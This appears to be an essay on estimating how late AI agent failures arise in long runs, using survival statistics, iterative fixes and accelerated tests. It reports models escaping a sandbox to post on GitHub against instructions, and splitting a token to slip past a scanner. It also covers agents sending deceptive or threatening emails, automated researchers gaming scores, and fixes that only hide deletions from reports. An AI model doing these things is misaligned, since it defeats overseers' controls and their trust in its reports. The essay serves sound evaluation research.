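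The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 13 models in 20 simulations. They labelled 12.6% as misaligned, meaning the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days (odds ratio 0.895, 95% interval 0.836 to 0.959). Over a year, that trend would reduce the odds by about three-quarters. The researchers had expected the rate to rise, partly because agents tend to lose coherence over long periods.

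Bankruptcy could produce this decline without any agent changing. If the agents that send the most misaligned emails go bankrupt first, the later emails come from better-behaved survivors. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing each agent with itself. The odds ratio was 0.89 within agents, and 0.86 with a method that uses only differences within each agent's emails. The loss of badly behaved senders therefore can't explain the whole decline.

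This check is possible because an agent can send many misaligned emails in one run. Data on first failures don't allow it, because they include at most one failure per run and nothing after it.

Bankruptcy could still affect the result indirectly. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If the worst offenders go bankrupt, the remaining agents may receive fewer such emails and so send fewer, even though none has become more honest on its own. The researchers also suggest that agents may test their competitors early and then settle into a routine, or lose interest in dealing with them as the year ends. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

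The labels add some uncertainty. In a set of 50 emails that one of the researchers labelled, the AI judge found only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned. A constant miss rate would have little effect on the trend, but one that increased over the year could create a false decline.

The study is a counterexample to the idea that agents always behave worse the longer they run. It doesn't provide an onset curve, because it measures the share of emails that are misaligned, not when the first one occurs. An agent that lies once in the first week and never again would count as improving, although its onset time is less than a week. A customer who can't tolerate even one deleted file needs to know the onset time.

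### Making the same task longer

Lengthening a single task can show directly whether the risk of an error changes as the task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn is equally hard.

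All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the trials within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Differences between trials can't explain the rise in the error rate, because selection only makes a hazard appear to fall.

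The researchers also measured how often a model updated the total correctly in each turn, whether or not the total was already wrong. Trials stayed in this measure after their first error, so survivor selection didn't affect it. Accuracy still declined as the task went on.

To find out why accuracy falls over a run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. The largest models tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

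Self-conditioning can't make a run's first error come sooner, because the run has no earlier errors to condition on. The result with an error-free history is therefore the relevant one for onset times, and it suggests that the hazard rises with length in smaller models and stays low through turn 100 in the largest ones.

Self-conditioning matters when small mistakes can lead to the serious failure being studied. If each mistake makes another more likely, the hazard of deleting a protected file could rise throughout the run, even if the hazard of a first small mistake is constant. In published records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks, the researchers judged that 20% to 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning. They relied on reading annotations, and they note that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

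Self-conditioning may also be avoidable. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of errors as with an error-free one. Removing older turns from the context helped models that did not reason first, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on the removed text. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help, and for some models the extra text filled the context window sooner and made later turns worse.

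## Evaluations repeated after each fix

Developers usually fix the failures an evaluation finds and then test the new version, often with runs of the same length. Each round removes failure modes that appear during those runs and leaves later ones in place, much as early failures remove the most failure-prone runs from a survival curve.

Suppose an agent has eleven failure modes. Ten each have a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour. The eleventh has a hazard of zero until hour 50 and 0.02 per hour afterwards. The modes act independently, so their hazards add up. Evaluators run the agent 100 times, for up to 20 hours each.

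Within the window, the total hazard is 0.1 per hour, so 86% of runs fail. Each of the ten early modes causes about 8.6 of these failures on average. The probability that a given mode causes none is (1 − 0.0865)^100, or about 1 in 8,500. The evaluators therefore have a 99.9% chance of seeing all ten, but they can't see the eleventh.

The developer then fixes the ten modes perfectly, without affecting the eleventh, and the evaluators repeat the test. All 100 runs are clean.

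| Hour t | S(t) before the fixes | S(t) after the fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 85 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.37 |

The fixes moved the median onset time from 7 hours to about 85, and a run of any length is now more likely to be free of failures. But every remaining failure comes after hour 50, far outside the evaluation window. These failures all come from the eleventh mode, whose hazard has not changed, so the fixes did not create them. Before the fixes, only about 1 run in 900 would have lasted long enough to fail from that mode, even without a time limit.

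Longer runs would therefore have revealed little in the first round. Even if the evaluators had let all 100 runs continue until they failed, there would have been an 89% chance that the eleventh mode caused none of the failures. After the fixes, a single 100-hour run has a 63% chance of revealing it. Fixing the early failures makes later ones easier to find only if the evaluators then lengthen the runs.

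People may also give the agent longer jobs after a clean evaluation. Suppose a customer gave the original agent only 5-hour jobs, and 39% of them failed. If that customer now assigns 100-hour jobs, 63% will fail, even though the fixed agent is less likely than the original to fail on a job of any given length.

### Rare failures and delayed failures

A failure mode can remain undetected through several rounds of testing because it is rare or because it starts late. The table compares the eleventh mode with a rare one that has a constant hazard of 0.0001 per hour from the start. It shows the chance that an evaluation reveals each mode if it is the only one left.

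| Evaluation | Total hours | Rare mode | Delayed mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 runs of 20 hours | 2,000 | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 runs of 20 hours | 20,000 | 86% | 0% |
| 20 runs of 100 hours | 2,000 | 18% | Nearly 100% |

For modes with constant hazards, there is a limit to how much risk can remain after a given amount of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived it for ordinary software. Let u be the total hours of use so far, across all runs. A fault with failure rate λ goes unnoticed for u hours with probability e^(−λu). If it does cause a failure, the developer fixes it at once. After u hours, its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

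λe^(−λu).

If λ is large, this is small because the developer has almost certainly found the fault. If λ is tiny, it is small because the fault hardly ever matters. To find the worst case in between, we set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

e^(−λu)(1 − λu) = 0, and so λ = 1/u.

Substituting this value gives a contribution of 1/(eu), where e is about 2.718. If the software started with N faults, its expected failure rate after u hours is at most

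N/(eu).

Calculating the limit on the failure rate doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes a failure. With 11 faults and 2,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.002 failures per hour, and ten times as many hours would lower it to 0.0002. The limit applies to the average over many systems, so an individual system can exceed it.

The derivation assumes that each fault's failure rate stays constant, that the developer fixes a fault the first time it causes a failure, and that fixing one fault doesn't affect the others. Bishop and Bloomfield show that breaking some of these assumptions has a limited effect. If the developer needs d failures to diagnose each fault, the limit becomes Nd/(eu). If a fix introduces a new fault, the hours before that fix don't count for the new fault, but this matters less as use continues.

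They also compared the limit with real failure records. In one experiment, three programs contained a total of 31 distinct faults, and most of the times between failures were longer than the limit implies. The one time that was far shorter came from a faulty correction. In data on telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times what the limit implies. It was lower after long use, apparently because engineers were installing the system at new sites, where different settings or patterns of use could trigger new faults.

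#### Why a delayed failure escapes the limit

After 2,000 hours of testing in 20-hour runs, the limit for the agent with eleven failure modes is 0.002 failures per hour. But after hour 50 of a run, the eleventh mode alone has a hazard of 0.02 per hour, ten times the limit. After 20,000 hours of testing in such runs, the limit falls to 0.0002, and the unchanged hazard is a hundred times the limit. The error is in the first step of the derivation, which gives the eleventh mode a probability of e^(−0.02u) of going unnoticed. The true probability is 1, because every test run ends before hour 50.

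Bishop and Bloomfield discuss a similar case, in which people start using software in a new way. At first the software has spent no time in the new use, so the limit on failures there starts again from infinity. They expect the limit to hold again once the software has spent enough time in every kind of use. That is plausible for a telephone exchange, but an evaluation that restarts the agent every 20 hours never reaches hour 50, however long the evaluators continue.

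Applying the limit to AI agents also requires a value for N, the number of faults. Software engineers can estimate it from the size of the program. For several of their data sets, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed it was one and a half times the number of faults already found. It is unclear what to count as a fault in a language model, because a single learned tendency may produce many different failures.

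### Fixes that postpone or hide a failure

A fix can stop working partway through a run, although we have assumed so far that each fix removes its failure mode completely. Suppose the developer adds a reminder about protected files at the start of every run, and the agent's software drops the reminder when it summarises older text at hour 30. The hazard from that failure mode is then zero until hour 30 and returns to its old level afterwards.

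If all ten fixes work this way, the second evaluation is just as clean as before, but the median onset time is 37 hours instead of 85, and S(100) is 0.0003 instead of 0.37. The agent is still safer than the original at every hour. But the fixes have moved failures past the end of the window, so in this case some of the late failures result from fixing.

A fix can also hide a failure that still occurs within the evaluation window. Suppose an agent deletes a protected file in 10% of runs and always mentions the deletion in its final report, which is all the evaluators check. The developer trains the agent until the evaluators find no deletions. The agent may have stopped deleting files, or it may only have stopped mentioning the deletions. The measured failure rate is zero in both cases, but the true rate could still be 10%. Evaluators could tell which happened by inspecting the files directly,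 but not by extending the runs.

### How two developers revised their tests

OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a real round of fixes. In one incident, the company ran the model on a public benchmark for training small language models and told it to post its results only to Slack, although the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

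In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces at runtime. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI says that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss this kind of behaviour. Its own earlier evaluations may have missed it because they ended too soon, or because they lacked the conflicting instructions and blocked routes that led to these failures. It is unclear which, because the company doesn't give the length of those evaluations, and the only timing it reports for an incident is the hour spent on the sandbox.

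OpenAI paused access while it revised its evaluations and safeguards. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and reports that training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the training removed the forgetting or postponed it. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time.

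The company tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It doesn't report how many runs took place in those weeks or how long they lasted, so the rule of three can't give an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention.

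Anthropic describes a similar sequence in its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Pre-release audits had not led the company to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. The company could not identify a single root cause, but it found that the biased reasoning it studied had become less common across successive production models, and it thinks changes in training are responsible. Without a known cause, it is hard to tell whether such a change removes a failure mode or only makes it rarer under the conditions tested.

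### Reusing the test that guided the fix

Replaying old failures can make a useless fix look good. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing on each of 1,000 tasks. It fails on about 50 of them, and the developer makes a change that has no effect. When the agent repeats those 50 tasks, it fails on only two or three, because chance determined which tasks it failed the first time. The change appears to have removed 95% of the failures. OpenAI notes that its replayed runs do not always repeat the original misaligned action. Its main result is how many such actions its safeguards caught, which is less distorted by this selection of past failures. However, OpenAI had designed those safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed.

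Choosing the best of many fixes creates another bias. Suppose a developer tries 150 fixes, each of which leaves a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each one in 100 runs. A given fix has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 150 shows none is 59%. A developer who reported only that fix would use the rule of three to claim a failure rate of at most 3%, when the true rate is 5%. Another 100 runs with the chosen fix would probably expose the problem, with about five failures.

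Rerunning the same tasks isn't enough to test a fix that the developer has adjusted to suit them. An agent trained never to delete one particular folder may pass every run that includes that folder and still delete others. To detect this, evaluators need tasks that weren't used to design or choose the fix.

### Evidence that fixes generalise

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used such held-out tests in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, the automated researchers proposed training methods and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The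 team hid a further benchmark from them and kept it for testing.

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The held-out benchmarks differed from those used for training in their scenarios, subject matter or format. The one for hidden instructions, for example, had the model act as an agent using software tools. The selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

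Chen and colleagues chose methods for further testing partly by their held-out scores, so they used a separate set of audits as the final test. In these audits, an AI auditor invents new scenarios. The selected methods did better than the baseline on almost every failure and audit length. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised.

The study also gives examples of the selection bias described above. The researchers warn that the best score is too high on average because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an automated researcher had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance.

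These results are good evidence that training does more than teach a model to pass the particular tests used. They are much weaker evidence about late failures, because the audits lasted one, three or five turns. A fix that works on new tasks at turn 5 might still stop working by turn 500. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that harder failures may appear only during agentic work over several days.

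Fixes can also have side effects. Scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the researchers' check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The drops may partly be noise, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods do weaken instruction-following. If an instruction is an agent's only protection against deleting files, a fix that lowers the hazard of another failure could raise the hazard of deletion.

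In an early experiment on a much stronger model, an automated researcher based on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the automated researcher optimised the audit score itself, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the held-out results.

### Whether iteration is enough

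Researchers disagree about how well this cycle can work for AI alignment. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, accepts that building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. If it works for AI alignment too, he argues, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. One such case is a problem that stays hidden, and Wentworth criticises training on human ratings because it can make a problem less visible without removing it.

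The cycle can also work for some failures in a system and not for others, as in the eleven-mode example, where it removes ten failure modes and misses one. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms asks whether careful iteration could turn an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations into one that accepts it everywhere. But he thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

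#### Testing a ship on a lake

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) makes the most detailed argument that repeated fixes will not be enough. A *corrigible* AI does not resist correction by its developers. Some researchers hope that a nearly corrigible AI will help them make it more corrigible, so that each round of fixes brings it closer to full corrigibility. Gillen expects this process to remove every problem that developers can detect and then "run out of fuel" before it reaches the main ones.

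Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Leaks and poor handling show up on the lake and are easy to fix. To prepare for the storm, the builders have to estimate the forces of the waves and the effects of salt, and work out how strong each part must be. He argues that AI developers lack a theory that would let them do the same. Their easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, and they can't tell whether this has removed the cause.

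For him, the storm is the situation after an AI has helped run ten large research projects, learned from them, made approved improvements to itself and thought hard about its own aims. Running the same tests for more hours would not necessarily reproduce these changes, because they come with experience and greater freedom.

Gillen considers the reply that every problem caught still improves the odds. He agrees, but thinks the improvement soon levels off. The eleven-mode example shows how. Fixing the first ten modes raises S(100) from 0.00002 to 0.37, and more 20-hour evaluations can't raise it further. The second evaluation is clean whether there are zero, one or ten delayed modes, but S(100) after the fixes would be 1, 0.37 or 0.00005 respectively.

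The disagreement is therefore largely about how many failures of this kind exist, and clean evaluations can't settle it. Gillen made his estimate by imagining designs that would pass every available test and fail later. He concludes that the iterative path is almost certain to fail, but calls the estimates very rough and admits that looking for flaws this way could make him overestimate the risk. Because of these caveats, his argument gives more reason to doubt a clean record than to be confident of disaster.

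A reader of the post asked whether an AI that still wants to help might notice a problem as it begins to emerge and warn its developers. Gillen accepted that this could happen, though he expects most such changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. If he is wrong, developers would get a warning of some delayed failures before those failures did any harm.

#### Drift over many modifications

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine a different worry, that repeatedly changing an AI could make it misaligned. Their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with the same imperfect checks. Developers correct the misaligned agents they catch, though these may later drift again. Undetected misalignment builds up because the agents that the checks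 miss are left uncorrected.

One simulation included 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy their misalignment was to detect. Misalignment built up more and more slowly because the agents that drifted fastest were removed first. The expected time until a remaining agent drifted grew in proportion to the number of steps, so after n steps the rate of drift is roughly proportional to 1/n, and the total drift grows like the logarithm of n. The same selection effect explains Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, where the most dangerous fault left after u hours has a failure rate of 1/u. When the simulation started with fewer slow-drifting agents, much more misalignment built up before the process slowed.

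In a second simulation, Clymer and colleagues trained a model with four parameters against a detector of misalignment. Each correction made the model more aligned and the detector slightly less reliable, until the detector rated the model fully aligned when it no longer was. Adding a large enough penalty for weakening the detector prevented this. Such a penalty could arise in practice if the detector relies on internal features that the model needs for its work.

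The researchers also fine-tuned two real models to see whether alignment drifts when nothing selects for it. Llama 70B hardly changed, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They call the results inconclusive. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or unproblematic, partly because developers may find better checks faster than new forms of misalignment get past the old ones.

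## Designing evaluations that inform about late failures

The first developer spent 3,000 hours on 300 runs of 10 hours. The same 3,000 hours would cover 30 runs of 100 hours. If none of those 30 fails, H(100) is at most 0.1 by the rule of three, so with 95% confidence at most 9.5% of runs fail by hour 100. This limit holds however the hazard changes over time, because the evaluators would have watched every run for as long as the customer plans to use the agent. The 300 short runs give the same limit only with an added assumption, such as a constant hazard.

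The short runs are much better evidence about early failures than the 30 long runs. They give an upper bound of 1% on the share of runs that fail by hour 10, while the long runs give an upper bound of 9.5%.

### Mixing short and long runs

A long run includes the early hours, so it also counts as a short run. The table shows the 95% limits for five ways to divide 3,000 hours into runs, assuming the runs are independent and none fails.

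| Runs of 10 hours | Runs of 100 hours | Most that fail by hour 10 | Most that fail by hour 100, for any hazard shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | No limit |
| 270 | 3 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.4% | 26% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.5% | 14% |
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The first few long runs add the most information for the budget they use. Three of them use a tenth of the budget and barely loosen the limit on early failures. A single long run would reveal a fault that affects every run, like the counter that overflows at hour 12. Detecting rarer late failures takes many more long runs. These runs should cover different tasks, because repeated runs of one task mainly provide evidence about that task.

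A strict test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails in 2% of 100-hour runs has only a 55% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. A plan with 48 runs that allows one failure supports the same 9.5% limit and raises that chance to 75%, but it takes 4,800 hours. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a planning method for self-driving cars that balances such chances against testing time. The method gives top priority to the consumer's risk, the risk that a bad system passes.

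### Extending runs that have not failed

Evaluators can also continue some of the runs that reached hour 10. Extending 30 of the 300 to hour 100 takes another 2,700 hours, and gives a 1% limit for hour 10 and a 9.5% limit for hour 100. They should pick the 30 at random. If they pick the runs that look least likely to fail, stopping the others is informative censoring, and they will underestimate the late hazard.

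Evaluators should also decide beforehand when to stop. Suppose 30 runs have a constant hazard of 0.005 per hour, so 39% fail by hour 100. If the evaluators check the results every 10 hours and stop after the first 10-hour interval without a failure, they have a better than 95% chance of stopping by hour 100. Their survival curve will then end in a flat section, although the hazard never fell.

A record with no failures doesn't have this problem. If all n runs are clean, the limit of 3/n on the cumulative hazard is valid no matter when the evaluators stop. The limit is wrong only if the runs continue past the hour when the true cumulative hazard reaches 3/n and none has failed by then, and the chance of that is only 5%.

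### Starting runs from a late state

Waiting 90 hours to observe the next 10 is expensive. If evaluators save an agent's complete state at hour 90, including its files, context and passwords, they can start many 10-hour runs from that point. These runs give evidence about one factor in

S(100) = S(90) × P(no failure from hour 90 to hour 100, given none before).

This method assumes that the saved state contains everything that affects later risk. Restarts from the same state also share any flaws in it, so 20 restarts from one state are much weaker evidence than one restart from each of 20 states.

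If evaluators have no long runs from which to save a late state, they have to construct one. They can fill the agent's context with an artificial history, as Sinha and colleagues did, clutter its file system and set its clock forward. They can also have a new model take over an earlier model's run at hour 90. This requires a stronger assumption, because the new model might never have got into that situation itself.

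Constructed states also create a selection problem. In the earlier example with two groups of runs, the hazard among survivors drops from 0.05 at the start to 0.0017 at hour 50, because nearly all the prone runs have failed. If evaluators put a fresh mix of tasks into hour-50 states, half of the runs will be prone again, and the measured hazard will be 0.05, about 30 times too high. If they save states only from runs that went well, the measured hazard will be too low.

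The developer can check the method inside the window by starting runs from a constructed hour-5 state and comparing their first five hours with hours 5 to 10 of ordinary runs. If deletions are too rare to compare, blocked attempts and small mistakes may be common enough. The check should also separate the causes of failure that are combined in a late state. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of how agents' success declines on longer tasks, tries to distinguish the effect of taking many steps from that of a long context. An artificial history reproduces the long context, but the agent hasn't taken the steps.

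Tests in artificial conditions can show failures that would not occur in real conditions, and can miss failures that would. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) cites a comparison of simulated and real track tests of a self-driving car. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

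### Accelerated tests

Engineers often have to predict a product's life in far less time than it should last. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a satellite project with eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. In an *accelerated test*, engineers make failures come sooner, for instance by using the product more often or at a higher temperature, and then calculate back to normal use. The simplest model assumes that time runs faster by a constant *acceleration factor*, A:

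P(T_test ≤ t) = P(T_use ≤ A × t).

A bearing in a washing machine has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. If the machine runs 14 times as often, at 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months. This calculation assumes that the number of loads before failure doesn't depend on how quickly they follow one another. The assumption fails for a toaster that has no time to cool between uses. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

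*Statistical Perspectives* suggests accelerating tests of AI systems with heavier use, noisy or hostile inputs, unfamiliar environments and deliberately injected errors. It says engineers probably can't speed up ageing, since software usually doesn't age. But programs that run for a long time without a restart can get worse as errors accumulate or memory runs out, a process called *software ageing*. Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, accelerated this ageing in a web server and obtained failure times seven times faster. When they then observed failures on the real system, the average time to failure was within their predicted 90% interval. Zhao, Jin and colleagues accelerated failures in a simulated online bookshop by making it use up memory faster. An agent that fills its context over four days is more like these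 programs than like software that handles each request afresh.

Many stress tests of agents are designed to find weaknesses, not to estimate life in normal use. Escobar and Meeker call the first kind of test qualitative and the second quantitative, and they warn that predicting normal use from a qualitative test is very risky. They also cite a costly effort to remove a failure that occurred only under high stress and would never have happened in use. Pan and colleagues propose testing agents with corrupted memory, traps in the content they read, and injected faults, to see how performance degrades and whether the safeguards detect and contain the damage. Such a test can reveal that an agent deletes files when its memory is corrupted, but to estimate S(100), the developer would also need to know how often memory becomes corrupted in normal use.

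#### An error in the acceleration factor

Suppose the developer thinks that deletions depend on how much text the agent has processed. The customer's jobs involve 20,000 tokens an hour, so the developer designs test jobs with 200,000 tokens an hour. If only the amount of text matters, A is 10. The developer runs 300 of these test jobs for 10 hours each, and 30 fail. S_test(10) is therefore 0.90, and the estimate of S(100) for the customer is also 0.90.

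The factor could be wrong, because heavier jobs may also differ in other ways that affect the risk. If onset times follow a Weibull curve with shape k, then

S(100) = 0.90^((10/A)^k).

| True value of A | S(100) if k = 1 | S(100) if k = 2 | S(100) if k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When the hazard rises steeply, a developer who overestimates A by a factor of two could promise that 90% of runs will be clean when the true figure is 43%. If A is 5, the test reached only the equivalent of hour 50, so the figures in that row also rely on the Weibull curve continuing to hour 100. If all 300 runs had been clean, a developer who made the same mistake would miss any failure that starts at hour 60.

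Uncertainty of this size is realistic. For an adhesive-bonded electronic part that normally works at 50 °C, Escobar and Meeker calculate that a test at 120 °C has an acceleration factor of 12.9, 24.5 or 46.4, depending on which plausible value they assume for one constant in the chemistry. They quote the engineer R. A. Evans, who thought factors of 10 reasonable but said much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

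A single factor may also not apply to every cause of failure. If a password expires after 24 hours, processing text ten times faster does not make it expire sooner. And stress can create new failures. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new failure mode appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those data, they got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

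The developer can check the factor by testing at several loads, including the customer's own. But failures are rarest at the normal load. In one of Escobar and Meeker's data sets, none of 30 devices failed at the normal 10 °C, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Nearly all the information came from conditions customers would never meet. Escobar and Meeker say such data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in the model. The analyst should therefore choose the load, the length of the test, the onset curve and the formula linking load to onset before seeing any results. *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests* (2025) lists these among the main decisions in a test plan.

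### Measuring what changes before a failure

In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the computer ran. In an online discussion of the report, Hefley pointed to a passage in which GAO reported that Army officials had assumed nobody ran the system for more than 8 hours at a time.

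The Patriot missile system might have gone through any number of 8-hour tests without a miss. But the clock error behind its later failure was 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100, according to published figures repeated in Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. An engineer who had measured the error at hour 8 and multiplied it by 12.5 would have predicted an error of 0.3438 seconds at hour 100.

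Engineers call this a *degradation model*. They measure something that worsens before the failure, fit a path to each unit's measurements, and extend the path to the level at which the unit fails. The light-emitting diode study mentioned above used this method because no diode had dimmed enough to count as failed by the end of the test. It defined failure as a drop to 60% of the original brightness, extended each diode's path to that level, and treated the predicted times as observed failure times. *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments* (Matias, Barbetta and colleagues, 2010) brought the approach to ageing software, where failures can take a very long time to appear.

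For the agent, the precursor might be how well it remembers its instructions. Suppose the instructions protect 50 folders, and every hour the evaluators ask a copy of the agent to list them. The agent forgets one folder every 5 hours on average. The evaluators also need to know how dangerous forgetting is, so they start some runs with a few folders missing from the instructions. They find that each missing folder adds 0.0001 deletions per hour. After t hours the agent has forgotten 0.2t folders, so

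h(t) = 0.0001 × 0.2t = 0.00002t, and H(t) = 0.00001t².

H(10) is 0.001, so 300 runs of 10 hours have a 74% chance of showing no deletions. H(100) is 0.1, so about 10% of runs fail by hour 100. The rising hazard in this forecast comes from two measurements, whereas the earlier Weibull forecasts relied on an assumed value of k.

The forecast assumes that the agent keeps forgetting at the same rate after hour 10 and that forgetting is the only cause of deletions. A few long runs can test the first assumption well, because every run shows how much the agent has forgotten, even if it deletes nothing. They are a much weaker test of the second, because another cause of deletions may not affect the agent's memory.

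Researchers have begun to look for precursors that apply to many kinds of agent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran 10 open-weight models through 23,392 episodes and looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is high when the agent switches among many tools. It signals a meltdown when entropy is above a threshold and has just risen sharply. They also ask whether a gradual rise in entropy before a meltdown could serve as a warning.

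This measure can't flag an agent stuck on a single tool, because the entropy is then zero, even though the researchers' definition of a meltdown includes repeating the same tool calls. Meltdowns were most common in the most capable models, at up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. To forecast deletions from high entropy, a developer would first need to show that it precedes deletions in particular.

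### Borrowing the shape from an earlier model

The developer may have an earlier model that customers have already used for days at a time. Suppose its cumulative hazard at hour 100 was 8 times that at hour 10. If the new model has the same ratio, the limit of 0.01 on its H(10) becomes a limit of 0.08 on H(100), and S(100) is at least 0.92.

This assumes that the new model is safer than the old one by the same factor at every hour. Fixing early failures breaks that assumption. In the example with eleven failure modes, the original agent had an H(20) of 2 and an H(100) of 11, a ratio of 5.5. After the fixes, 100 clean runs of 20 hours give an upper bound of 0.03 on H(20). Multiplying that by 5.5 gives an upper bound of 0.165 on H(100), so S(100) should be at least 0.85, but the true value is 0.37. The old ratio came mostly from the ten modes that the developer had removed.

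A developer with several earlier models can check how stable the ratio is by using each one to predict the late failures of the next. If the ratio varied from 5 to 40, the forecast for the new model should cover at least that range. Evidence from other developers' agents is a weaker basis for a forecast. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which is some evidence that every step carries the same risk of failure. But the study measured task completion, and rare deletions may follow a different curve.

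### Stating the result

A useful report includes a claim about the evaluation window, a range for later times, and the late hazard that would change the decision. For the 300 clean runs, we can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail by hour 10. The report should give the range for later times along with the assumptions behind it. In the earlier table of Weibull shapes, S(100) is at least 0.96 if k = 0.6, 0.905 if k = 1, and 0.37 if k = 2. Without any assumption, S(100) could be close to zero.

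Escobar and Meeker recommend varying doubtful assumptions to see how much the answer depends on them. In a test of metal springs, they changed the formula that relates compression to life, and the estimated number of cycles by which 10% of springs fail dropped from 900 million to 84 million. The data favoured the first formula but couldn't rule out the second.

To find the hazard that would change the decision, suppose the customer accepts a probability p of failure by time t. The cumulative hazard can then reach −ln(1 − p). After subtracting the upper limit for the window, we divide what is left by the remaining hours:

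h* = (−ln(1 − p) − H(τ)) / (t − τ).

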